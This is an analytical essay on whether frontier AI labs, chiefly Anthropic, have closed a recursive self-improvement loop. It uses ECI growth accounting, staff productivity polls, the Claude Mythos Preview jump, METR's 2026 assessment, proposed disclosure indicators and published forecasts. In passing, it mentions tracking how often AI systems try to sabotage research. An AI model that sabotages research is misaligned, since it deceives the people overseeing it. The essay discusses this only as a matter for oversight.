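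This is good evidence about the present but weak evidence about a closed loop. A leader that has to keep improving to stay ahead will struggle to keep its lead if improvements get harder to find, but will be well placed to keep it if each improvement makes the next easier. Today's loops appear too weak to sustain acceleration, so we should expect a close race now, whichever side is right about the future.

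Judging by the June scores, if a loop closed, two labs would be more likely than one to pull away from the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a month apart on the ECI, and a lead that short would give at most about a threefold advantage on the accelerating path. Google was about five months behind, which would put it at about a 35-fold disadvantage if the gap in scores came entirely from software. But Google designs its own chips and has more computing power than most labs can buy. If it could use that power to do research faster than the leaders, it could still catch up.

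## Deciding whether a lab has closed the loop

The loop condition describes a lab with fixed staff and chips, but every real lab has been adding both. To judge one, we have to separate what AI contributed from what new staff and chips contributed, then ask whether AI's contribution is growing fast enough to sustain progress without more of either. Four checks help: subtracting the effect of compute growth from the gain in capability, looking for acceleration where staff and compute are flat, comparing what each model adds to research with what the previous one added, and testing new models on work the lab didn't train them for.

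### Subtracting compute growth

Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year and an e-fold increase in efficiency or training compute is worth 6.5 ECI points. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range they cite, the expected gain is

$$6.5\,(\ln 3 + \ln 4.5) \approx 17 \text{ points a year}$$

The best ECI score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates chosen. Continued growth in compute and algorithms at their earlier rates is therefore enough to explain this pace without a new loop.

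| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in training compute | Expected ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 17 |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 15 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 13 |
| 10 times | 4.5 times | 25 |

The last row uses Ho's estimate of efficiency growth, which fits the record badly. If efficiency had grown tenfold, compute would have had to stop growing for the ECI to rise by only 15 points. Either efficiency has grown more slowly than Ho estimates, or the ECI doesn't capture all of the gain.

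The loop can also strengthen without changing the trend. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold while efficiency growth rose from threefold to 5.4-fold, the index would still gain 17 points a year. Outsiders couldn't easily detect this shift, because many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

### Holding staff and chips flat

A lab won't freeze its whole research programme, but it could freeze a small part by giving one team a fixed cluster and each new model as it arrives, then recording how long each doubling of efficiency takes. The team couldn't use discoveries from the rest of the lab, because those would bring in outside effort. If the doubling times kept getting shorter, that would be close to a direct observation of a closed loop. Two or three short doublings wouldn't be enough, since a growth spurt produces those too.

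A slowdown in chip supply would be a rougher test. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved at their old pace, the ECI should gain about 13 points a year. A gain of 17 would mean something other than compute had sped up. We would have to wait at least one model generation for the result, because new models depend on chips and ideas from earlier months.

### What each new model adds to research

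Anthropic's staff polls allow a crude comparison between models. Todd reports that in February 2026, researchers' median estimate of their productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 was twofold, and the mean was 2.5-fold. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview two months later was fourfold.

If AI gave no uplift in February 2025 and Anthropic's models gained about 15 points over the following year, the first twofold gain works out at about 4.6% per point. Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the index, so the increase from twofold to fourfold works out at about 9% per point, or 6% if we start from the February mean. Each point seems to add more uplift than before, but all these figures are below the 15% threshold, even before we allow for labour being only part of research.

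The polls are weak evidence even for the direction. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the April poll as informal, opt-in and conducted on Slack. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have anchored their answers. A randomised comparison of two successive models would provide much better evidence.

### Work the lab did not train for

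Labs can raise scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests. An outside evaluator can check for this with tasks written after the model finished training, in fields the lab had little reason to target. If the gain in scores shrinks sharply on those tasks, much of the apparent progress came from training for the tests.

This check can't show what caused a real gain, because a larger training run would also improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. A lab could fail the check and still have closed the loop, if the acceleration is narrow.

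### Ranking the evidence

An observation is useful if it is much more likely with a closed loop than without one. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a lab has closed its loop. An observation with an 80% chance of appearing if the loop is closed and a 40% chance otherwise raises our estimate only to 18%. An observation with a 50% chance if the loop is closed and a 2% chance otherwise raises it to 74%, even though a closed loop would fail to produce it half the time.

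The table ranks the main observations from most to least informative. The order is a judgement, since nobody has seen a closed loop to test it against.

| Observation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency doublings keep getting shorter with staff and chips flat | A growth spurt, if there are only a few doublings |
| In randomised trials, each ECI point adds more research output than the last, and enough to meet the loop condition | Staff getting better at using agents |
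| Progress holds its pace after compute growth slows | Delayed benefits from earlier compute, or more spending on data |
| Capability rises faster than before, including on unfamiliar tasks | A larger training run, hiring or a human discovery |
| Capability rises faster on the lab's own tests | All of these, and benchmark tuning |
| AI does more of the work, or revenue grows faster | Wider adoption, with no change in the pace of research |

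Epoch's index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, but this was probably a false sign of a closed loop. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the change came at least 18 months before AI coding tools did much to help researchers. He suggests that labs were scaling up new methods from a very low base, which would speed up progress temporarily, until those methods became expensive.

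Revenue can mislead in a different way, because total growth can speed up when the mix of companies changes. Todd finds that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's had.

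Todd also watches the rental price of chips, which should rise if the value of AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips. Prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Outsiders can track this price, but they can't tell from it whether the demand comes from customers or from automated research.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most disputed case so far. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on the company's own version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview landed well above that line. Anthropic estimated that progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times as fast) if it began with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends almost entirely on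 a single new model over two months.

A larger training run could explain the jump. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. If Anthropic's index rises with compute as Epoch's does, at 6.5 points per e-fold, about 2.4 times as much training compute as the trend implied would be enough to produce that gap. Todd notes that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that its training took around 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, though that could still be above Anthropic's own earlier trend.

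Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, rather than to scale or significant help from the models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public. The researchers should know where their main ideas came from, though they might overlook many small ways AI saved them time in coding and debugging. Anthropic also had an interest in this answer, because a finding that AI caused the gain would have brought it closer to a threshold in its safety policy.

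Analysts also disagreed about whether there was a jump. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry trend. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that this wasn't an independent test, since both charts start from Anthropic's data. The conversion may also contain errors, because its score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. Anthropic's scores could have jumped and still be on the industry trend if the company had been behind the frontier and was catching up.

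Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on Anthropic's old trend. Forecasting AI Futures takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview hadn't yet sped up Anthropic's research enough to affect other models. But Opus 4.7 was a smaller class of model and came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help. Because training runs last months, any such benefit would appear mainly in models from the second half of 2026. In the spring, an unusually large training run was a better explanation for Mythos Preview's departure from the trend than AI's help with research, and both Todd and Forecasting AI Futures considered it plausible.

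### What labs could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies could track. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The indicators in the table are more useful for judging whether a lab has closed the loop.

| Indicator | What it could show | Main weakness | Sensitivity for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
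| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result | Whether progress is speeding up | Doesn't identify the cause | Low to moderate |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Hard to compare over time | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Which tasks AI has taken over | Misses thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
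| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | May rise until AI can do the last human tasks | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between uses | Whether more goes to AI researchers | Also changes with the market | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing labour | Also rises with larger training runs | Moderate |

Only the first row measures the pace of progress. The others measure automation or its likely effects, so they are most useful alongside the first. For example, if efficiency improved faster while research compute and headcount stayed flat, that would be much better evidence than any one indicator alone.

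Most of the indicators also lag behind events. Automating the last human task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the measured share of automated work.

Burtsev focuses on how much of AI's help reaches the next model. His "operational closure" is the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing, integration and training. The recursive reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

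where $a$ is the potential gain, $\chi$ is operational closure and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If $a$ is 1.6, $\sigma$ is 1 and half the gain gets through, the number is 0.8 and the loop fades. If better testing lets 70% through, the number rises to 1.12. The lab has then closed its loop without making its AI any better at research.

A lab that has closed the loop might notice nothing at first. With a reproduction number of 1.1, a half-year delay and a difficulty that damps gains at a rate of 100% a year, Burtsev's formula implies that the effect of a small improvement would grow by only about 6% a year. Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal without closing the loop. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number stays below one throughout, yet AI reaches an illustrative threshold for superintelligence about 22 years sooner than without feedback.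 He has no direct estimates of how strong the feedback is or how fast difficulty rises, so the simulation shows only that such a speedup is possible.

Cunningham and colleagues want data that would replace such assumptions: training compute, a breakdown of research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest that labs publish their total research spending and an index of input prices. If spending rose fourfold while input prices fell by 20%, research effort would have grown fivefold. An outsider could compare that with growth in efficiency to estimate the returns to research, without learning what the lab was working on.

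### Who could check

Outsiders can estimate a lab's headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, and can use company accounts to estimate roughly how it divides its compute. They can't see how much compute labs devote to AI researchers, or how well the models that labs keep in-house score. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure of training compute.

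An independent group working inside a lab can see more. Anthropic shared an internal review and some results of its own monitoring for signs of acceleration with METR for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement on whatever the lab withholds from them. Chan and colleagues also warn that a company might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention. An outside group could reduce that risk by running the staff surveys itself and choosing which records to audit.

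### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Chan and colleagues quote a version that sets the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic has to judge whether the faster pace is sustained and whether AI caused it. Before reaching the threshold, the company plans to monitor all of its own AI development and make its models harder to steal.

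Anthropic's test differs from the loop condition. AI could pass it by doubling the pace of research once and then adding little more, without closing the loop. A weak loop could also close well before the pace had doubled. Still, a doubling caused by AI would mean its contribution had become large, and a lab can look for one without freezing its inputs.

Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The comparison with staff is relevant to automation but doesn't settle how fast research is progressing, since a tool can speed up researchers without replacing them. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that the model had saturated the autonomy tests, so Anthropic was relying on general impressions. Anthropic's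 August risk report still put its models below the threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was less sure. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose possible risks early, so the statement is a warning rather than a finding that the definition has been met.

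### METR's estimate for October 2026

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It had spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewing staff. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times.

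The scores included three internal models better than any the public had seen. From around October 2025, the scores rise about twice as fast as before, which is close to Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.86 times as fast from Opus 4.5 onward. The two estimates share some data, but METR's includes several more months of models. So the Mythos Preview jump now looks less like a fluke than it did in April.

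METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Without that help, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's range gives multipliers from 1.2 to 2.1. This fits Anthropic's statement that it was near its threshold, if the comparison is with the recent past. The 2018–2024 baseline in the quoted policy makes the threshold easier to reach, because progress was slower for most of those years.

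Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research itself must have sped up by more than the overall pace, because AI assistance doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. By the growth accounting, if Anthropic's pace went from 15 to 30 points a year while its training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, its yearly efficiency growth must have risen from about 2.2-fold to 22-fold. If its compute was growing tenfold a year instead, tenfold efficiency growth, which is Ho's estimate for the industry, would be enough.

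Compute growth is therefore central to the dispute. Hyperdimensional, whose author works for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute the gains to spending on compute that is growing even faster than capability. Rodriguez says METR ruled this out, although Anthropic was using more compute. Epoch's estimates suggest that spending has grown by an average of a little over fourfold a year since 2023, but an average could hide a recent surge. Anthropic could help resolve this by publishing how much compute it used to train its last few models.

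The timing is also a problem, because the steeper line starts in October 2025, when AI helped researchers much less than it did a year later. METR accepts that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but doubts that these explain why it has lasted. But for the line to stay about equally steep, the original cause would have had to fade about as fast as AI's help grew. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking whether it happened.

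Even if METR is right about the cause, a line that is twice as steep but still straight doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate passes a version of the first check, because METR looked at compute and rejected it as the cause. It provides little evidence on the second, because Anthropic's chips, staff and spending on AI researchers all grew during the year. On the third, it shows that AI contributes a lot, but not whether the newest model adds more per point than the one before. On the fourth, it covers only well-specified tasks. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) keeps that limit, describing faster improvement on "certain tasks", but much of the wider discussion leaves it out.

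The signs from other labs are mixed. Naam's reading of OpenAI's records suggests that the length of real research tasks agents can finish is growing slowly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the researchers who concluded this year that productivity gains were still too small to trigger an explosion. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal blog, that Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models, which is a form of feedback, but he didn't say how strong it was.

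The same blog reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent, relative to a 2024 baseline, to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If this doubled the lab's effective labour, and labour has a weight of one-third, research would go about 26% faster. A lab could therefore have a model with this rating and still be far from closing the loop.

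The next year of scores could be more informative than the last. If AI has given the lab a one-time boost, Anthropic's line should stay about as steep or bend back towards the old trend. If the loop has closed, the line should keep getting steeper, even when compute growth slows.

### Forecasts and their record

Published forecasts ask different questions, and only some concern acceleration.

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
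|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR pilot study, August 2025 | Will the growth rate of effective compute triple by 2029? | Median of 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | Median of 8% |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, will an AI system exist that could autonomously build its own successor? | 60% |
| Forecasting AI Futures, spring 2026 | Will AI be able to automate all AI research before 2028, if regulation and other constraints mostly don't interfere? | Roughly even odds |
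| 205 experts on a long-running panel | If AGI arrives, when? | Median of 2050, with a middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with broad human-level ability. Clark's question is about automation, so the answer could be yes even if each successor was a smaller improvement than the one before. The panel's question is broader still, because a lab could close its loop with AI that was poor at most jobs.

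The METR pilot study asked directly about pace. The current rate is about 17 ECI points a year, so tripling the growth of effective compute would mean about 51 points a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic would put that lab halfway there, 15 months after the forecasts and more than two years before 2029. If that estimate holds up, the 8% forecast looks too low. But the speed-up may not last, and one lab's results on well-specified tasks might not settle a question about effective compute.

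None of these questions has reached its deadline, so the record is mostly shorter-term predictions about Mythos Preview. In the spring, Todd favoured a fluke or an unusually large training run as the explanation for the model's jump, and Forecasting AI Futures called the jump a likely outlier. METR's later data make a fluke less likely, though a large training run may still have contributed.

Extrapolating the jump produced a much worse forecast. Forecasting AI Futures described a scenario, which it called unlikely but not impossible, in which time horizons doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. After seven months, AI would have been completing tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work. By November, the reported horizon for recent models was only about one working week.
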